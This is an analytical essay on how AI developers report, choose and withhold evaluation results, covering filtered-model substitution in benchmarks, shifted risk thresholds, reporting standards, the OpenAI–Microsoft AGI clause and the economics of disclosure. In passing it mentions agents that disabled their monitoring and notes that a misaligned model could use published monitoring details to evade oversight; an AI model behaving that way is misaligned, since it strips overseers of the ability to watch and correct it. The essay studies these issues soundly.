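A published score can belong to a model customers can't use, as in the December preview of o3. Singh and colleagues note that Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the version on sale. In safety tests, such a mismatch usually understates the released model's abilities rather than overstating them. An early snapshot tends to be weaker than the finished model, so a developer that tests early and keeps training may report less danger than the released model poses.

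Safeguards can change a model's score without changing the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had filters covering hacking, biology and some other subjects. Only a small group of vetted partners could use the unfiltered Mythos 5. For each test in the system card, Anthropic chose one of the two and stated which it had used. Most outside testers could use only Fable 5, and because of its filters, their results on some questions did not measure the model at all.

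*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how testers could end up grading a different model's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in place of Fable 5. The coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered. The programming interface that most testers used refused flagged requests. Testers could then count the refusal as a failure or set up Opus 4.8 to answer instead.

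Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Anthropic's support. It ranked the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 first on its index of ten benchmarks, with 64.9 points. Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8 per cent of tasks, whereas Anthropic had said that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The figures need not conflict, since a session is not a task and the index contains more science questions than ordinary use does.

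Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also describes frequent refusals on biology and hacking questions. When Fable 5 refused, the company used Opus 4.8's answer instead. It then published a second set of scores counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index score barely changed, but on GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, which means Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

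The problem persisted with the next version in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that substitutes helped on 195 of the 262 tasks in one benchmark, SRE Bench. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the same model, substitutes wrote only about 4 per cent of the output across its index.

| Model and test | Score with substitutes' answers | Score with those tasks as failures |
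|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

A third option is to grade only the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a score of 22.8 per cent on this basis, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8. But the filters had removed many of the science tasks, so the remaining tasks were not a fair sample of the exam. On all tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 per cent and Anthropic's product, in which Opus 4.8 contributed to about a third of the tasks, scored 22.0.

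Even a model's refusal rate can depend on the scaffold used to test it. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on one biology benchmark with two scaffolds, and the model refused 49.3 per cent of the time with one and 16.8 per cent with the other. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not hand over its secret questions.

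Customers want scores that reflect what the product delivers, substitutes included, while a government worried about model theft or ways around the filters needs the Mythos 5 results. The testers and Anthropic both labelled their figures. A less careful developer could take its coding score from the unfiltered model and its biology score from the filtered one, then print them in the same table without labels.

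### Moving the line

A hazard score means little until the developer says what score would count as dangerous. If the developer changes that threshold, a model can look safer even though its test results are the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because both versions are public. The December 2023 version tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical, and could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower with safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also kept only the two highest grades, high and critical.

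The biology threshold also changed. Under the 2023 text, a model reached High if it could help someone with basic training create a weapon, or if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The 2025 text limits High to helping novices with known threats. Helping experts with new threats now counts only toward Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert develop a less dangerous new threat would have met the old definition of High but not the new definition of either High or Critical.

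OpenAI said it narrowed the list so that the framework would concentrate on severe harms that are plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This approach is defensible because persuasion causes harm gradually and through many people, so a release test may be a poor tool against it.

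The timing of the change is a reason for suspicion, but not much more. In 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, one grade below High, but the two grades were far apart. Medium meant about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, and High meant as persuasive as the best human persuaders. No public evidence shows that a test result prompted the change. OpenAI also announced it, whereas in outcome switching, the equivalent practice in drug trials, researchers report a different measure from the one they planned and don't mention the change.

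A developer can also keep a threshold's definition unchanged and admit that a model is close to meeting it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. It added, more informatively, that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

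### What the reports leave out

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, would expose most of the choices described above, at least for chemical and biological benchmarks. A report that follows it names the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test. It describes the elicitation in detail and gives the number of runs, the uncertainty, and summary figures such as the average and best scores. It compares the model with human experts or explains why such a comparison would not make sense. It also describes what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether the developer specified that evidence in advance. Finally, it records how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

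Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind STREAM, then applied it to three model reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report. But for its best-documented test, OpenAI's report met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

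Omitting a comparison can hide danger. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how capable it had become. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans faced a harder format on one test, but that would make them look worse than they were only on that test.

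The other case is a virology test in which a model has to find the faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, so o3 looked no more dangerous than o1. When the test's makers later ran both models in their recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. A reader of OpenAI's report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, although OpenAI concealed nothing. It stated which format it had used, and the test's makers published their recommendation only after the report came out.

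These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little to grade. A good mark would not prove that a test was sound, because STREAM covers how developers report their tests, not how well they run them. It also can't reveal a test that a developer never mentions.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No report printed a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks or described its elicitation in full. None specified concretely what result would have overturned the company's conclusion, so a developer can decide what a score means after seeing it.

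## Did the Microsoft contract keep OpenAI's capability scale unpublished?

A developer that publishes a capability scale before testing a model has less freedom to decide afterwards what a result means. OpenAI drafted such a scale in 2024, in a paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", but did not publish it. In June 2025 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that people inside OpenAI had given its contract with Microsoft as a reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI denied this. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and some of its rights would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people.

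### The paper

OpenAI presented the five levels to its employees in July 2024, and Bloomberg soon reported them. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Level 1 is chatbots, Level 2 is "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person, Level 3 is agents that take actions, Level 4 is innovators, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organisation. Bloomberg's source said that OpenAI was close to Level 2 and planned to share the scale more widely soon.

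The version of the paper that WIRED saw, dated September 2024, defined the levels in more detail. A Level 1 system uses language fluently and does many tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system can do tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. The paper put most of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and said that some were approaching Level 2. It described a range of abilities instead of giving a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague. By late 2024 the paper was close to release. According to WIRED, a copy editor had been hired to finish it, and images had already been made for a blog post promoting it.

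As WIRED describes it, the draft contained no alarming test result, so withholding it was less serious than withholding a virus trial would be. The outline of the scale was also already public. But if OpenAI had published the definitions, readers could have used them to ask OpenAI which level each new model had reached, and why.

WIRED's sources said the specific claims in OpenAI's unpublished paper could have made it harder for the company to declare later that it had reached AGI. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), a blog summary of WIRED's article, describes a dispute over the Microsoft contract that extended to OpenAI's unpublished research. OpenAI called the five levels an early attempt at terminology and said the document was not a scientific research paper. OpenAI's side said instead that the paper went unpublished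 because it fell short of technical standards.

### What the contract said about AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public at the trial in 2026. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

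OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI, and that decision would cut Microsoft off from the new technology. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because, according to The Information, people in the industry then regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The definition left the board wide discretion. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. A model that does nearly all office work but can't repair a boiler would pass or fail depending on whether physical work counts. The definition also didn't specify how the board should test the system, or whether the system had to be cheaper than the people it outperformed.

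In 2023 the companies added a financial test, which WIRED's source called "sufficient AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of The Information's reporting on the test, which drew on documents OpenAI gave to investors. OpenAI limited its investors' returns at the time. According to the summary, it would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Someone would still have had to forecast those profits, because the test was based on the systems' ability to earn the money.

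When Microsoft invested in 2019, its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an email that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a return of $92 billion on its early investments. If that was Microsoft's share of the $100 billion, the profit test mainly protected Microsoft, which would keep its access until the technology could pay nearly all that the company hoped to earn. But this connection is an inference, and the two figures may measure different things.

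Press accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the board's power to declare AGI. The Information's wording, "only when", suggests that it did. WIRED's source described two separate routes. The board could still declare AGI on its own under the general definition, and Microsoft would then lose the AGI technology and the revenue from it but keep everything developed earlier. A claim to have reached "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's approval.

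If the profit test was the only one left, the five levels could hardly have restricted OpenAI, because a list of tasks that a model can do is little evidence of whether it could earn $100 billion. The contract would then have been a poor reason to hold the paper. If the board kept its power, a published scale could have been used to challenge its decision.

### From expert panel to fixed payments

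The companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI declares AGI first, and an independent expert panel now has to verify the declaration. OpenAI still controlled the timing, since the announcement describes no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process. GeekWire writes that the panel itself has to make the declaration, which does not match the published terms.

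Whether OpenAI had reached AGI now mattered much less, because Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032 either way. But reaching AGI would still end several of Microsoft's other rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI has been reached were unchanged. The statement did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The companies then changed the terms again, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

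| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
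| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended; products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpreted the wording about technology progress the same way. They are right about the payments, and exclusivity can't end at AGI because it has already ended. But the announcement doesn't mention the research rights or the expert panel. In October OpenAI had defined those rights to include models intended only for research or internal use, so AGI could have ended Microsoft's claim to some of the models that outsiders know least about. The announcement doesn't establish whether the companies dropped that condition in April.

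Microsoft and OpenAI may have changed their terms again after April. On 28 July 2026, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But the loss of exclusive access he describes matches the April terms, so his article may be a late report of the same deal.

### Which company would a published scale have helped?

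While OpenAI was preparing the paper, it and Microsoft were heading into a difficult negotiation in which each could hurt the other. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap on investors' returns. According to GeekWire's documents, it needed Microsoft's consent to change its structure, because major decisions required the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. A large investment led by SoftBank later depended on the same change.

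OpenAI's own leverage was the possibility of declaring AGI. A person familiar with the negotiations told reporters that OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a path to a better contract. This could work even if they never invoked the clause, as long as Microsoft believed that they might and that a court might uphold the decision.

The September draft would have weakened that threat. Windows Central reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration and could sue for bad faith, though the case might have dragged on. Suppose OpenAI had published the draft and then declared AGI a year later with a model that could do an expert's one-hour tasks but couldn't yet work reliably for a week. In a lawsuit, Microsoft could have used the paper as evidence that the model was well below the top of OpenAI's own scale. The refusal to define AGI would also have helped Microsoft, since a company that calls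 the term too vague will struggle to persuade a judge that it has reached AGI.

OpenAI could have answered that a scale with no mark for AGI does not commit the board to any particular level. Fortune (2024) had already complained in July that it was unclear where AGI fell on the scale, and asked whether Level 4 would qualify or whether a Level 6 would follow. According to WIRED's description, the paper left that question open. The paper would have made a very early declaration of AGI look foolish, but would have restricted OpenAI much less once its models reached the upper levels.

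Published levels could also have made it harder for OpenAI to delay declaring AGI. If a later model clearly did the work of an entire organisation, employees and critics would have asked why the board had not made the declaration. OpenAI might have had good reasons to wait, such as needing Microsoft's consent or its computers. Delay would generally have suited Microsoft, which kept its rights in the meantime.

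A high estimate of OpenAI's models therefore strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position against Microsoft, but the draft's estimate was low, which favored Microsoft. If the contract did stop the paper, the likely motive was to preserve OpenAI's bargaining power. Microsoft need not have asked for anything, and it had more to gain from the paper's publication than from its suppression.

### Contract or quality?

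The contract explanation rests on WIRED's unnamed sources, but the circumstances support it. The clause was valuable, the paper was relevant to it, at least under WIRED's account of the terms, and the companies were about to renegotiate. The copy editor and artwork also suggest that the paper hadn't failed a scientific review, because a company usually settles a paper's content before paying for either. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a publicity team can start work while reviewers are still arguing, and executives sometimes first read a paper when it is nearly done.

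The quality explanation is also plausible, because the five levels mix abilities, such as reasoning and taking action, with a role, doing the work of an organisation. A reviewer could fairly have asked why the levels came in that order, since a system might invent a new drug before it could run a small office, and what test would place a model at each level. OpenAI's remark that this was not a scientific paper is a less convincing reason for not publishing it, since companies often publish discussion papers and blog posts. Fortune noted that Google DeepMind had published its own scale of AI progress in 2023, so a company could publish a paper of this kind if it wanted to.

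The two explanations could both be true, even though precise claims would have caused trouble under the contract and vague ones would have failed a technical review. A single draft could be precise enough about Level 2 to raise legal concerns but too vague about Level 5 to pass the review. Different people at OpenAI may also have objected for different reasons, in which case WIRED's sources and the company could each be honestly reporting what they heard.

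The contract probably came up in OpenAI's discussions, because WIRED's sources said it did and OpenAI had a real interest at stake. It is unclear whether the paper would have appeared without the contract. The company's denials are weak evidence on this question because it has a stake in the answer, and the sources' accounts are also weak because they may have seen only part of the decision.

Internal records could settle this, especially dated reviewer comments, drafts, and any legal advice about the paper. If reviewers asked for experiments that the authors never ran, the quality explanation would be better. If reviewers approved the paper and a lawyer then asked the authors to remove passages about AGI, the contract would be the likely cause. Such records sometimes become public in court, as Microsoft's emails did in Musk's lawsuit, although GeekWire warns that those filings are a partial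 selection made to support his case.

### Other contracts with a capability trigger

If a contract ties money or rights to what a model can do, the parties have an interest in how they describe its abilities. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, takes in $10 billion a year and pays a partner 20 per cent of it until its model scores 70 on an agreed exam. The model scores 66 with one attempt per question and 74 with ten. If the contract doesn't specify the number of attempts, the choice between these two accurate scores is worth $2 billion a year. Larkfield has a reason to publish the 74, and its partner would prefer the 66.

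Which score Larkfield prefers depends on what the trigger does. If a score of 70 instead required Larkfield to pay for expensive security, it would prefer the 66. A company with both kinds of obligation might prefer to publish neither score until it knew which one it needed. This interest can affect staff who have never read the contract, who may hear only that the legal department would like a paper to wait.

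OpenAI's October 2025 agreement contained at least two other technical conditions. OpenAI could release models with downloadable weights if they met "requisite capability criteria", which the announcement did not explain. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power. Such limits are easier to enforce honestly than limits on ability, because an auditor can count chips and hours, while measuring ability requires the parties to agree on a test and on how hard to try to get the model to do well on it.

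An expert panel limits self-serving descriptions because neither company has the final word, but it does less to inform the public. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members, describe what evidence they would see, or promise to publish their findings. A panel could have settled the dispute between the companies in private, and the public would have learned only that a payment had stopped.

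The April 2026 amendment removed the largest of these incentives. OpenAI no longer saves money by claiming AGI, and Microsoft no longer loses its share of revenue if the claim succeeds. OpenAI's researchers could now publish a capability scale without giving Microsoft an argument about those payments. But we can't infer from the amendment why the paper stayed unpublished in 2024. Withholding it now would also prove little, because a draft that places most models at Level 1 is badly out of date.

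OpenAI has other commercial reasons to control what people learn about its models, and Microsoft still has an interest in what they learn. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, so it gains when customers and investors believe that OpenAI's models are strong. It has also become more of a competitor, since it is now building its own frontier models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

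The amendment may also have removed a check. Under the October terms, a panel of outside experts had to agree before OpenAI could end its payments by declaring AGI. Unless the panel still applies to the research rights, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would no longer require anyone to verify a public claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

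## Why would a developer hold results back?

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was an unusual reason to keep a paper private. Most reasons for holding results back apply to every developer. Economists have studied them since the early 1980s at other companies that know more about their products than buyers do. The early papers concluded that hiding a bad result should not work.

### Why silence should fail

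*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can publish a true result or withhold it. Both show that if buyers know a seller has a result, they take silence to mean the worst possible result, so every seller publishes.

Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer knows its own model's quality. If no developer publishes results, buyers assume each model is average, at 0.5. That estimate is too low for a model at 0.8, so its developer publishes, as does every other developer with a model above 0.5. Buyers now know that the remaining models lie between 0 and 0.5, so they lower their estimate for those models to 0.25. Developers with models above 0.25 then have a reason to publish, and the estimate falls to 0.125. After ten rounds, only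 developers with models below about 0.001 still withhold their results.

Economists call this process unraveling. It can't stop partway, because the average of the results below any cut-off is lower than the cut-off, so the silent developer with the best result always gains by publishing. Real companies and buyers can skip the rounds if they can work out in advance where the process ends.

Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, list several conditions the argument depends on. What the company publishes must be true, perhaps because an auditor checks it or a false statement would lead to a lawsuit. Publishing must be free, and the audience must know that a result exists. If all these conditions held for AI developers, readers would find a missing virus trial as alarming as a published one with the worst possible result.

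### Doubt about whether a result exists

Company managers often keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. Dye (1985) proposed an explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it further. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

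The same example shows how much a developer can hide this way. Let p be the probability that a developer has a result, and let t be the cut-off below which developers hide what they have. Out of all developers, a share 1 − p have no result, and their average quality is ½. Another share, p × t, have a result below the cut-off, and their average quality is t/2. When buyers meet silence, they therefore expect a quality of

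[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t].

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, since otherwise the cut-off would be somewhere else. Setting the expression equal to t and simplifying gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0.

The positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of all developers that stay silent is s, and a fraction 1 − s of those silent developers are hiding a result.

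| Probability that a result exists | Developers hide results below | Share of developers that are silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Developers can hide many bad results even when buyers have little doubt that a result exists. In the last row, only one developer in a hundred has no result, yet that is enough to let one in eleven of the others hide theirs. Buyers rate every silent developer at 0.09, which is correct on average. The developers who lose most are those that never ran the test, because their models are average but buyers treat them as nearly the worst.

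Honest developers would therefore gain from a public list of the tests each company has run, even one without scores. If the list were complete, readers could tell whether a company that reported no result for a test had withheld the result or never run the test.

A developer can withhold a result more easily when outsiders don't know whether it ran the test. Readers assume that a company launching a coding product has tried the popular coding benchmarks, so they notice a missing score. Hardly anyone outside the company knows whether it ran a particular trial involving students and a virus. The theory predicts that developers will withhold bad results mostly from tests that outsiders have never heard of, which include many dangerous-capability tests.

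A developer may also stay silent because publishing is costly. Verrecchia showed this in 1983 with a model in which everyone knows that the company has a result. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs an amount c on the same scale. A developer then publishes only when its result is more than c above the quality buyers expect from models with no published result. If developers withhold results below a cut-off t, buyers expect an average quality of t/2 from those models, so the cut-off is 2c. At a cost of 0.1, developers withhold every result below 0.2, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody publishes.

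Verrecchia assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same for every company, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. For an AI developer, the cost probably rises with the result, because competitors can learn more from a stronger model's results and a stronger model attracts more regulation. Developers could then withhold some of their best results.

### What each audience rewards

Whether a result is good news depends on who reads it. A developer gains by overstating a model's ability to customers. OpenAI's 2025 launch page, *Introducing GPT-5*, advertises that the model scores significantly higher than any earlier model on HealthBench, a test of health questions that OpenAI had published that year. The claim may be accurate, but a company that writes the test, runs it and sells the product has many chances to favour itself. Customers can correct for some exaggeration by trying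 the model on their own work.

Investors usually reward high scores too, although the Microsoft contract shows that an individual investor can have unusual interests. Studies of ordinary companies suggest that investors may not be told everything. Smith cites work by Berger and Hann (2007) on managers who withhold the results of separate business divisions, even though their internal accounts show them. But managers also publish forecasts of poor results more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit from investors who learn the bad news too late.

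Whether publishing a result helps or hurts a developer against its competitors depends on what the result reveals. If a record score comes from a secret method, publishing it may persuade a smaller company to give up on a rival product. If a result shows that a well-known method still improves with more money, every competitor learns that it should spend more. Smith makes this distinction for companies in general and concludes that they tend to publish the first sort of news and hide the second. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's internal measurements gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

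A developer usually wants regulators to see less danger. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a company could attract scrutiny by admitting that models doing important internal work have high autonomy or little human oversight. They also acknowledge that publishing only a summary can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike how the models are used. A company that wants a defence contract, or rules that burden smaller rivals, may instead have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

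A legal duty to publish adds a penalty for withholding results, but a developer may still withhold them. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies under such a duty weigh the penalties for being caught against what they would lose by complying. A small fine years later may not deter a developer if publishing would delay a launch.

The risk of being sued gives developers another reason to write less down, because a recorded test result can later prove that they knew about a danger. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own report on agents that had disabled monitoring. Company lawyers who read the complaint will see that OpenAI's candour gave the state material for its case. But the case would probably look worse for OpenAI if it had hidden the report and the state had found it, so fear of litigation can also favour disclosure.

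Impressive results also help a developer recruit and keep researchers, while alarming ones can lead to resignations and leaks, so the company gains by emphasising its models' abilities and downplaying their dangers to its own staff. It also has reason to control what staff tell outsiders. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, place a team of six inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects readers from office rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that would be hardest to get elsewhere.

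A system card reaches all of these audiences at once, so a developer can't show each one a different result. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news provokes someone else to act against the company, so the company may publish only middling results. An AI developer in that position would prefer a hacking score high enough to impress customers but low enough not to worry a government.

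Anthropic published a near-perfect score on its Firefox hacking test, which doesn't fit that prediction. The company may value its reputation for openness, or an alarming hacking score may also help sell the model to people who defend networks. The prediction describes a temptation to withhold results, but companies can resist it or have stronger reasons to publish.

### When it pays not to know

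Before it has any result to hold back, a developer decides whether to run the test and how hard to try, and a safety policy can make a positive result expensive. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, must spend $200 million on security if a test shows that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Thorough elicitation has a 60 per cent chance of showing this, and a quick test has a 20 per cent chance. Choosing the quick test lowers the expected cost from $120 million to $40 million. If the quick test does not find the ability, Larkfield can truthfully report that.

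Skipping the test saves even more and leaves no result for a journalist or a court to discover. In Dye's model, it also helps other companies hide their results, because each developer without a result makes it easier for another that is hiding one to claim it never ran the test.

Developers also have reasons to test thoroughly. A company needs to know what its product can do, and an attack that uses an untested model could cost far more than $200 million. Abilities overlap, so a low hacking score looks odd beside a record coding score. The way thresholds work gives developers an incentive to test weakly, but this only predicts how they might behave. A weak test may instead result from a shortage of specialists or reluctance to delay a launch.

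### Good reasons for secrecy

Some results should stay private even if the developer has no selfish reason to withhold them. If Larkfield's students failed to grow a virus until the model corrected one step, a full report would include the step and the correction. Publishing that report would give the same help to anyone who wanted to make a weapon, including people with no access to the model, and the information could not be taken back.

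Trade secrets deserve protection too. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company that had to publish how it did so would be paying for its competitors' research. Charnock and colleagues point out that even information about how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new model long before its release. If competitors learned that the company had moved much of that power to internal use, they might speed up their own AI research, which would be bad for safety as well as for the company.

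A developer may also hold results back for security. If it publishes exactly how it monitors its agents, an attacker can plan around the monitors. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use the same information. Publishing a list of flaws found in a test is also dangerous until someone has fixed them.

Finally, a measurement may be too unreliable to publish. Suppose three of four students succeed with the model's help and one of four succeeds without it. If the help made no difference and each student had an even chance of success, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would still appear about 14 per cent of the time. Publishing results from such a small trial could alarm or reassure the public without good reason. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two leading tests of how well AI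 agents automate research and programming, are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power.

All four reasons are strong enough that requiring developers to publish everything would be a mistake. But developers can easily use them as pretexts, because outsiders can't inspect material that a company calls too dangerous or unreliable to share.

One way to tell whether a company's stated reason for withholding results is a pretext is to check whether it also withholds the conclusion. Larkfield can write that its model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous biological task without naming the virus or the step. It can report that it found serious flaws in its monitoring and fixed them. If a trial was unreliable, it can give the sample size and say that the result was inconclusive. Its explanation is believable if it publishes the conclusion and withholds only the details. If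 it hides both from everyone, including officials who could read them in confidence, its stated reason explains why it withheld the details but not why it withheld the conclusion.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

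Publishing a result is sometimes dangerous, for example if criminals could learn from it that a particular model is currently worth attacking. A result can also reveal a company's commercial position, since competitors may learn a lot from a single number. These risks justify delaying a result or reporting it confidentially more easily than they justify never disclosing it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar approach for details about internal models, which auditors and regulators would see first and the public after a short delay.

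A company can also pass the test and still mislead through its wording of the conclusion, as with the summary of Anthropic's staff survey that METR called inaccurate. So it also helps to ask whether the company applies its reason for withholding results evenly. If a developer calls small trials unreliable when their results are alarming but publishes equally small trials when their results are reassuring, it is choosing what to publish based on the results.

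### OpenAI's perplexity curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a series of internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. No law required it to publish them. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, then averages these values over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

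According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, where lower is better. The typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the mathematics model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. The chart ends with an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model.

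Pachocki wants developers to compare models by this measure and to base shared safety standards on it. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to exceed common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date.

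Under Grossman and Milgrom's theory, OpenAI should have published the scores years earlier. Dye's explanation for withholding them doesn't fit, because developers train their models to predict text and track how well the models do it, so nobody could doubt that OpenAI had the scores. Verrecchia's explanation fits because publishing would have helped OpenAI's competitors. Pachocki also says that it would have helped them, and adds that the urgency of shared safety measures now outweighs this disadvantage.

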